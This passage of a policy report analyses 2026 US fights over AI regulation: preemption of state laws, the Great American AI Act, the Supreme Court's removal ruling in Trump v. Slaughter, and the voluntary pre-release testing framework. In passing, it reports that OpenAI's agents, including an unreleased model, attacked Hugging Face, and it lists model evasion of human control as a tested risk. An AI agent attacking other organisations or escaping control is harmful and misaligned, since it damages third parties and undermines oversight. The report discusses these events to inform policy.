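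The White House had earlier said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. A ban on fake nude images is a central example of such a law, so the filing gives other states a reason not to rely on that promise. The order's exception for child safety applies only to the statute it told advisers to propose and does not restrict the task force.

At the end of November 2026, the federal campaign had not produced a court ruling on whether a state AI law was valid. The two cases also reveal little about the frontier laws. SB 53 has no rules on discrimination, so the Colorado argument would not work against it. A challenge would probably have to rely on free speech or interstate commerce.

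The department would also need a company willing to sue, or a way to sue alone, which Jung thinks is harder. Zimmermann (2026), *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law before it passed. xAI might be willing to sue, but a judge could ask why the law is too burdensome for one developer when its rivals accept it.

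### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

After its orders produced little, the administration returned to Congress. The White House framework of 20 March 2026 recommended a statute that would preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" and protect children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The recommendations would not preempt any state law unless Congress enacted them.

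Several lawmakers tried to override state AI laws. Blackburn, who had helped remove the moratorium, published a draft that would override state laws conflicting with its provisions. Unlike the moratorium, her draft offered federal protections in return, which helps explain her change of position.

The most serious attempt came on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people use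 AI once it is on the market.

This proposal would have overridden less state law than the 2025 moratorium but affected the frontier AI laws more directly. Colorado could have kept regulating employers who screen applicants with AI. The main duties in SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois would probably have lapsed because they fall on developers. The proposal's audits would have gone beyond SB 53 and been more frequent than those in Illinois.

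Whether that is a good trade depends on who enforces the federal rules. A president who disliked them could have declined to enforce them, as Trump did with the TikTok law, and the states could not have stepped in for three years. If Congress had passed the draft in late 2026, the bar on state rules would have lasted through the rest of Trump's term and most of the next president's first year. The three-year limit made the draft easier to undo than the moratorium, but it gave developers a reason to wait out both sets of rules.

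House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Their AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and one of its leaders, Valerie Foushee, opposed any preemption of the states. Labour unions and consumer groups also objected, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption clause narrowly and to settle doubtful cases in favour of the states.

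Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the three subjects of the state frontier laws. In November Trahan proposed a revision that would let stronger state laws stand. The Democrats won the House that month, so from January 2027 a ban on state duties without strong federal ones has little chance of passing.

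### One national rule or fifty

The order justifies a single standard mainly on cost. Fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, especially for start-ups, and a slower American industry could lose ground to China. Republicans also complain that large Democratic states write the rules for everyone. Developers don't make a separate model for each state, so California's training requirements affect people in Texas, who had no vote on them.

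The argument about California's reach is reasonable, particularly for frontier models. The argument about start-ups does not apply well to them, because SB 53 puts its main duties only on the largest companies. AEI also found that the three frontier laws overlap a good deal, so a company's safety framework for one state will meet many of another's requirements. The argument about compliance costs is more plausible for businesses that only use AI. Of the 26 laws in 2025 that put duties on private parties, 16 covered these businesses. Some of these businesses have small legal departments but operate in dozens of states.

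Defenders of state law reply that Congress keeps proposing to remove state rules before it has written any of its own. Cantwell cited state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate the industry immediately but preserve the states' ability to oversee it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

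Their letter is a better argument than the claim that states already provide a working check. The attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and states have few technical staff and no access to classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. Most of the people in this dispute, including the attorneys general, want federal rules but disagree about whether states may go further. Until those rules exist, removing state law would leave developers with voluntary agreements, their own policies and their duties in Europe.

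### What the threat changed in the states

The threat did not stop states from legislating. Legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and by mid-June the White House had given no sign of withholding money from a state over its AI laws, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month Trump issued his order. The Illinois audit bill passed almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the AP that people in the state are "pretty independent."

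Supporters of the order would cite Colorado as their example, since the state abandoned a law soon after the federal government challenged it. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mostly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

But the lawsuit doesn't seem to have caused the retreat. Polis, a Democrat, had signed the original act but supported the 2025 moratorium, and the legislature had already postponed the act's start. In November 2025, before Trump signed the order, MultiState predicted that legislators would scale the act back in their next session. The lawsuit probably made the retreat quicker and easier to defend, and it may have weakened those who wanted to keep more of the old text.

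The evidence of a federal effect is stronger for bills that had not yet passed. Although Democrats controlled Virginia, its legislators held back on AI bills in 2026 because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department's failure to publish its list may have helped the administration, since no legislature could be sure its bill was safe.

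The White House also directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah. In Utah it opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans, and the bill did not pass. A Republican legislator has much more to lose from a quarrel with Trump than Edly-Allen does, so the pressure may have kept frontier rules from spreading to Republican states. Those states would have been the most useful politically, because a Republican Congress can more easily override a law that exists only in California, New York and Illinois than one that Utah also has.

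The general move towards narrower bills is harder to attribute to Trump. The Associated Press traces it to governors who had vetoed or blocked broad bills as too hard on the industry, and California's veto came four months before Trump took office. States instead passed laws on specific problems, particularly chatbots that talk to children. Republican-run Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska did so in 2026, as did Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon.

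States can also act without passing new laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *A view from DC*. They relied on ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Great American AI Act would have left in force.

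## Presidential control over independent regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, the federal counterpart of the consumer laws that those eight states used against OpenAI. Under Biden, it used the ban against companies selling AI products. Congress had designed the FTC so that a new president could not take it over immediately, but the Supreme Court ruled that design unconstitutional on 29 June 2026. The design had been the usual American way to keep a regulator steady across elections, and the obvious one to copy for a permanent AI regulator.

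### The design and the 1935 case

The president appoints the FTC's five members with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party, and their seven-year terms end in different years. By law, a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A new president could choose a chair from the sitting members but had to wait for vacancies to get a majority. Congress first tried a similar structure in 1887 for the commission that regulated railways, and later used versions of it for nuclear power, energy markets and product safety.

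Franklin Roosevelt challenged the independence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1933 by dismissing William Humphrey, a Republican commissioner who disliked his programme. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Nine years earlier, in a case about a postmaster, it had held that presidents may dismiss executive officials as they like. The justices reasoned that the FTC was different because its work was "quasi-legislative" (filling in the details of laws) and "quasi-judicial" (judging cases), and concluded that it exercised no part of the president's power.

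Removal protection slowed changes in agency policy but did not prevent them, and the FTC's priorities changed with each recent president. Protection also kept members of the losing party on the commission, where they could vote and publish dissents. When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a Republican chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. That left two members from each party. Trump's nominee for the fifth seat was awaiting Senate confirmation, so he could expect a majority within months without dismissing anyone.

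### From White House review to *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 18 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which required all agencies, "including so-called independent agencies", to send their significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. The order also made the president's reading of the law authoritative for the whole executive branch, as Manes (2025) explains in *Executive Order on ‘Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies’*. It exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy but covered its supervision of banks, according to Reg Report's *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies* (2025).

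In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In all, he removed dozens of officials from protected posts, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Slaughter won in the lower courts, which noted that the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same clause. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement in September 2025 and agreed to hear the case.

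The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who needs officials to help carry out the laws. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for a six-justice Supreme Court majority that a president who cannot dismiss those officials cannot answer for what they do. He found the same view in the First Congress, which assumed in its 1789 laws creating the first departments that the president could dismiss their heads.

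The 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, could survive this reasoning only if the FTC exercised no executive power. The FTC now enforces about 80 statutes. It writes binding rules, judges cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. The Court had classed each of these activities as executive in later cases, and in 1988 it had acknowledged that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive even in 1935. The majority therefore overruled the decision and struck out the removal protection, but left the FTC and its powers in place.

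### The democratic argument and the dissent

Supporters of presidential control think it makes government answerable to voters, who can remove a president but not an FTC commissioner. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame, "and whom to fire". He also argued that commissioners who are independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they come to depend more on Congress. In support he cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who joined the dissent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump executive order puts independent agencies on a leash* makes a more practical case for Order 14215, arguing that independent commissions had issued costly rules without the White House review that other agencies face.

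Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts, added that neutral experts had never really run the commissions. Humphrey had lost a Senate race and seems to have got his post mainly through party loyalty. The argument has not come only from Republicans. In 1937, a committee that Roosevelt set up complained that independent agencies had become a "headless 'fourth branch' of the Government".

The argument has some force for AI safety too, because removal protection would help whichever side filled the seats first. If Congress had created an AI commission with removal protection in 2025 and Trump had filled it with opponents of regulation, some of them would still have been in office in 2032, under a president elected in 2028 on a promise of strict testing.

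Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the Constitution values stability and impartial enforcement as well as accountability. The Constitution does not mention a presidential power to remove officials. The First Congress put the vice president and the chief justice, whom the president could not dismiss from those offices, on a commission that managed the national debt. More than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies modelled on the FTC. She thought presidents already had enough influence, since they chose the chair, shaped the budget and could remove members for neglect or misconduct.

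Sotomayor also explained that the other safeguards, such as required seats for both parties and seven-year terms, do little if the president can dismiss members at any time, including everyone from the other party. She called the ruling a "bait and switch" on Congress, which had created dozens of agencies believing that their members would have some independence.

Gorsuch shared part of this worry. He thought Congress might never have given the commissions so much power to write rules and judge cases if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress may not be able to take the power back, because a president can veto the attempt. Gorsuch also warned that a company out of favour with the White House could now face several coordinated agencies at once. This is a serious concern for AI, because if a regulator could stop a model's release, the president could use it to block releases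 by a company the government was fighting in court, as it was fighting Anthropic in 2026.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court ruled 5 to 4 in *Trump v. Cook* that the removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is constitutional and that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing. Trump had tried in August 2025 to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* explains.

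The majority relied on history, treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress chartered those banks in 1791 and 1816, and both influenced monetary policy without being fully under presidential control. A president could still dismiss a Federal Reserve governor by establishing a legal cause more carefully than Trump did, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026). Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the justices did not settle how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors are protected from dismissal without cause.

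An AI regulator would probably not qualify for the majority's exception, because the exception depends on a particular historical tradition and no early American institution resembles an AI regulator. One could still argue that presidents are tempted to approve a risky model for short-term growth, much as they are tempted to push for low interest rates before an election. Sotomayor asked why such reasoning should stop at monetary policy.

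### AI cases at the trade commission

The FTC's AI work shows what changed in practice. In September 2024 it announced cases against five companies under Operation AI Comply, which Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes. One of them, Rytr, sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that wrote customer reviews and testimonials. The commission thought the feature was likely to help users post false reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then one of its two Republicans, voted against the case. Rytr settled, and a final order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering the review-writing service.

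FTC orders normally last twenty years, but the Rytr order lasted a year and six days. The July 2025 Action Plan directed the commission to review all its final orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and the Rytr order was the first to be set aside, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The commission's only two members, Mark Meador and Ferguson, who was by then the chair, made the decision on 22 December 2025. Rytr agreed and waived its rights in the matter, so there was no losing party to appeal.

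The FTC gave two reasons for reopening the settled case. It concluded that the facts alleged in 2024 did not break the law, a judgement that any new majority might reach. It also found that the order in the case burdened AI innovation, contrary to Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI and the Action Plan. Congress had meant the FTC to be independent, but the agency treated the president's policy as a ground for reopening the case six months before the Supreme Court ruled that it had to answer to him.

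The dismissals probably affected the result. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that Ferguson and Meador were the only members of the five-seat commission. If Slaughter and Bedoya had remained, the vote would probably have been a 2–2 tie, which would have left the order in place until Trump filled the fifth seat. Removal protection would have led to some delay and a published dissent, but the order would still have been at risk once the commission had three Republicans.

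In its announcement, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or deceive customers about what their AI can do. It also wrote to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the letters as a move from policing tools to policing the people who misuse them. The rule, which had gone through public comment, outlasted an order that rested on a single settlement.

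This shift on fake reviews also matters for frontier AI safety. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" (also quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). Frontier safety laws depend on the opposite idea, that developers should answer for dangerous uses they can foresee. An FTC that takes Mufarrige's view is unlikely to make up for the lack of a federal statute, although the two commissioners might judge a model that helps make weapons differently from a review generator.

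The ruling made little immediate difference at the FTC, because the Democrats had been gone for fifteen months. Two days after the ruling, Ferguson and Meador voted to seek comments on the draft policy against state AI laws that Trump had ordered the previous December. But the next president can also dismiss every commissioner on the first day and direct their Senate-confirmed replacements, so AI enforcement may now change faster and further after each election.

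### Career officials

The Court's decision concerned agency leaders. Most federal work on frontier models takes place in ordinary departments, whose heads never had removal protection. The director of the government's AI testing centre had none either, and the centre's senior officials began answering to the White House in 2026. Continuity there depends on career staff. An agency can normally dismiss them only for a stated reason, such as poor performance, and they can appeal.

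The civil service laws exempt jobs of a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character", and Trump has used this exemption to weaken civil service protection. He created a category for such jobs by executive order in October 2020. Biden revoked it in January 2021, and Trump revived it on the day he returned to office. A 2024 Biden regulation delayed the change until the Trump administration finished replacing it in early 2026. As Gorsuch noted in his opinion, the new rule moves "tens of thousands" more positions in both ordinary and independent agencies into the exemption.

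How far the exempt category reaches into AI testing depends on who decides what counts as policy. Running a test is technical work, but advising a minister that a model is too dangerous to release could count as policy advice. An official in the category who gives that advice could lose their job without the usual right of appeal. Less job security would also make it harder to recruit testers, who can already earn much more in industry.

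Courts might not uphold a statute protecting these employees from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service explains that older Supreme Court decisions let Congress restrict the dismissal of some lower-ranking officers, and that *Slaughter* may have put those decisions in doubt. At the hearing, the government did not deny that its reasoning extends to those officers. If the Court accepts that reasoning in a later case, Congress could lose its power to protect some of the people who do the testing as well as those who run the agency.

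### What a legislature can still do

The ruling limits how far Congress can protect a regulator's members from removal, but not what it can tell them to do. A legislature that wants steady AI rules therefore has to put more of the policy into the statute. A law telling an agency to keep frontier models "reasonably safe" leaves each president to decide what that means, whereas a law requiring developers to submit the results of named tests 30 days before release leaves much less to decide. Precise duties would also be less open to legal challenge if the Court adopted Gorsuch's proposal to enforce limits on how much lawmaking Congress can hand to agencies. But detailed rules go out of date quickly, and only Congress can update them.

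Precise duties don't guarantee enforcement. Roberts listed deciding whether to sue among the core executive powers and cited an earlier ruling that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers. A president who dislikes an AI law can leave it unenforced, as Trump did with the TikTok law, and can now dismiss any commissioner who objects.

Statutory deadlines help with tasks that have a definite end, such as publishing a testing standard, because under the Administrative Procedure Act a court can order an agency to do something specific that the law requires by a certain date. Since 2024, courts have also interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies, so the president's reading of an AI law would bind federal employees but not judges. *Slaughter* leaves all of this in place. But somebody has to sue, and court review protects companies from a strict regulator better than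 it protects the public from a lax one, because a developer burdened by a rule can nearly always show an injury, while a citizen who fears a future catastrophe usually can't.

Congress could also keep the commission structure but change its voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to approve any decision. The FTC can act with two members because its own rules count only those in office. If a statute instead required four of an AI commission's five members to approve any decision, a president who dismissed the two members from the other party would leave three, who could not issue or repeal rules.

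Such a deadlock stops releases if developers need the commission's approval before releasing a model, so the president has a strong reason to appoint members whom the other party can accept. If developers may instead release anything the commission has not banned, a deadlock prevents new bans, and a president who opposes regulation may be happy to leave the seats empty.

An expert body that only investigates and reports has a better chance of keeping its independence. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". GAO already does such work for Congress, under a head who serves for fifteen years and whom the president cannot dismiss. A similar body could examine frontier models and publish its findings even if the White House objected. But Roberts also wrote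 that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, so forcing a developer to hand over a model might count as executive power. Relying on consent would avoid this problem, but the body would then have the same weakness as the current testing centre. A government can also easily ignore a report, as it did GAO's finding that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in force.

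The ruling affects private lawsuits less, because the people who bring them are not federal officers whom a president can dismiss or order to stop. A statute could let people sue a developer whose model injured them, or let employees sue a company that punished them for reporting a danger. In federal court, though, plaintiffs must have suffered a concrete harm, even where Congress has created the right to sue. Lawsuits over a catastrophe would therefore come after it, although the threat of damages might make developers more careful beforehand. The White House has also resisted private enforcement, as it did with the TikTok law.

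The ruling does not apply to state agencies, because it interprets the part of the federal Constitution that deals with the president. California's constitution lets only the legislature remove a member of the state's utilities commission, by a two-thirds vote of each chamber and for causes such as neglect of duty. The state could give an AI board similar protection, which the Board of Frontier Models proposed in the vetoed SB 1047 would not have had. No new president or governor could then dismiss the board's members on taking office, though Congress could still preempt the law it enforced, and the board would have access to classified information only if the federal government shared it.

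## The return of pre-release testing in 2026

President Trump signed his own order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, a little over sixteen months after he revoked Biden's and with no election in between. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a way for the government to examine the most capable models before their developers release them. In its opening, Trump still takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers.

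In April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and withheld it from the public over safety concerns. The White House had set out to free AI from government, but by early May it was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

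Pre-release testing had never stopped. The Commerce Department's centre had examined models by agreement with their developers since 2024, under both presidents. But no presidential order had specified which models agencies should examine or for how long.

### The draft that Trump withdrew

Trump nearly signed an earlier version on 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. That draft would have let companies submit their most advanced models for vetting up to 90 days before release.

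David Sacks, an investor who had led AI policy in the White House and still advised Trump, called him that morning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly told Trump that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and slow American developers down. Trump told reporters that he did not want to do anything to hinder the country's lead over China.

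Fortune (2026) reported that two other developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated support for the voluntary system. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent belonged to a faction in the administration that wanted Trump to sign the order, while officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office were open to the objections. Days earlier, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

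Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed an order that Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) called "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The order cut the government's access to a model from 90 days to 30, still more than the 14 some industry officials had wanted, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, suggested that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

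Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter window and reports that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for a clause that rules out licensing. The leaked draft already contained that clause, so if they secured it, they must have done so before the cancelled ceremony.

The cut to 30 days made the testers' job more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, a think-tank analyst, who pointed to a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. At that pace, the government would have about six models in the queue at any time under a 90-day review, and about two under a 30-day review.

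### How the order works

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a test and a procedure. The Treasury led the work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones.

The test is a classified set of benchmarks for what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies set a threshold, and a model that scores above it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and White House advisers.

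The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

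A threshold based on tested abilities is less exposed to policy drift than the computing thresholds in Biden's order and SB 53. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory system of licences or permits for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because it does not stop officials from using powers granted by other laws. A later section expressly preserves whatever authority statutes give to agencies.

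### The June directive and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used such a power. On 12 June Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 commercially with strong safeguards against misuse. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

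Commerce often sends private letters of this kind, for example to stop exports of chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. But it had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This time, the department also treated use of the model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still pending in Congress. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

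The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic, which is an interested party, also noted that the US government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so taking part in voluntary testing had not protected the company from a compulsory measure. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

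Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not direct it, to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. It told customers that this was a short-term step until the framework existed, Fortune (2026) reported, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

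The Commerce Department's centre then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model widely on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch. A White House official objected to reports that the government had approved the release, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop* on the lifting of the restrictions, 2026).

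### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it would not say what was in it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that people outside the government had expected to see the framework, because the order classifies only the benchmarks and the threshold. The next day officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which accepted it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

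Outsiders' knowledge comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. A group of officials from across the administration reviews each model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

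Employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would address a danger that most earlier proposals missed, which is that a model can cause harm before its release. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The accounts are second-hand, though, and the rule may be narrower than it sounds.

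The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap for safety, because testing before release matters most for models that can't be withdrawn afterward. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that most worry US officials, although their developers would be unlikely to send unreleased models to an American intelligence agency. Companies that publish their weights disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review, but some customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

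*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ARI wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

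There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Published tests could show attackers what to look for, and developers could tune their models to score just under the threshold. Neither reason applies to the review procedure. Publishing who reviews a model and what a company can do if it disagrees with the result would reveal nothing about cyberattacks.

### Biden's order and Trump's order compared

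| | Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority and the developers' consent |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, until Commerce set its own threshold | Models above a classified threshold for cyber abilities |
| Risks | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
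| Who tests | Developers, with NIST guidance | Government agencies, with the NSA deciding which models count |
| What the government gets | Reports on training plans, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What the public can read | The threshold and NIST's guidance | The order, but not the threshold or the framework |
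| Compulsory for developers | Yes | No |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The two orders arguably serve the same function, since both let the government learn what a frontier model can do before the public gets it. Trump's order goes further in one respect. Under Biden's, officials would have read a developer's account of its own tests, which could have been poorly run or too favorably described. Trump's lets officials try the model themselves and have a say in who uses it first.

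In most other respects the new system is narrower. The benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but is mediocre at hacking might not be covered. The Commerce Department's centre tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new assessments to build on that work. Biden's order listed evasion of human control as a danger, but the new one covers it only when a model escapes by hacking.

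The government also learns about a model much later than it would have under the reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024. Officials would have known about large training runs in advance and could have prepared tests before the model existed. Trump's framework brings them in when the model is nearly ready to sell and the developer has good reason to want a quick answer.

The 2026 order is therefore closer to an expansion of the centre's voluntary testing than to a revival of the reporting duty Biden imposed. Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly thought the May draft mostly added coordination to the existing agreements. No federal order or law has yet replaced the reporting duty.

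### Whether a developer can refuse

In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software security company Black Duck, called the voluntary system "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He may be right that no statute clearly lets a president make a company hand over a model. But Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand information about models, and nothing suggests that Trump could not have done the same.

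Formally, a developer can refuse to take part and release its model the next day. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that developers would have this freedom in practice. He told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that looked more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Ropes & Gray made the milder point that voluntary systems tend to become the standard by which others judge companies, so companies that do not take part may face informal pressure.

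Events in June support Thierer's argument as it applies to the strongest models. Every leading developer saw Anthropic lose the use of its two best products for more than two weeks because of a letter that nobody outside had seen. Two weeks after that letter, White House officials asked OpenAI for a limited release, and refusing would have been a considerable risk. The administration may not have meant its request as a threat, but it had already shown what it could do to a developer, and no court had yet ruled on whether that was legal.

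The pressure was uneven. Companies with less advanced systems and companies that publish their model weights seem likely to fall outside the framework. The pressure may also depend on which company is involved. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The later request to OpenAI makes the dispute less likely to be the full explanation, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got a legal order.

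Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the administration in August what standards it uses to judge a model a security risk, what legal authority it has, which agencies decide, and what a company can do about a decision. They argued that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price mattered more to those customers, but agreed that the unpredictability made things worse.

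A published rule with a right of appeal would have been formally stricter but perhaps less restrictive in practice, because developers could have planned around it. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set out a transparent process.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

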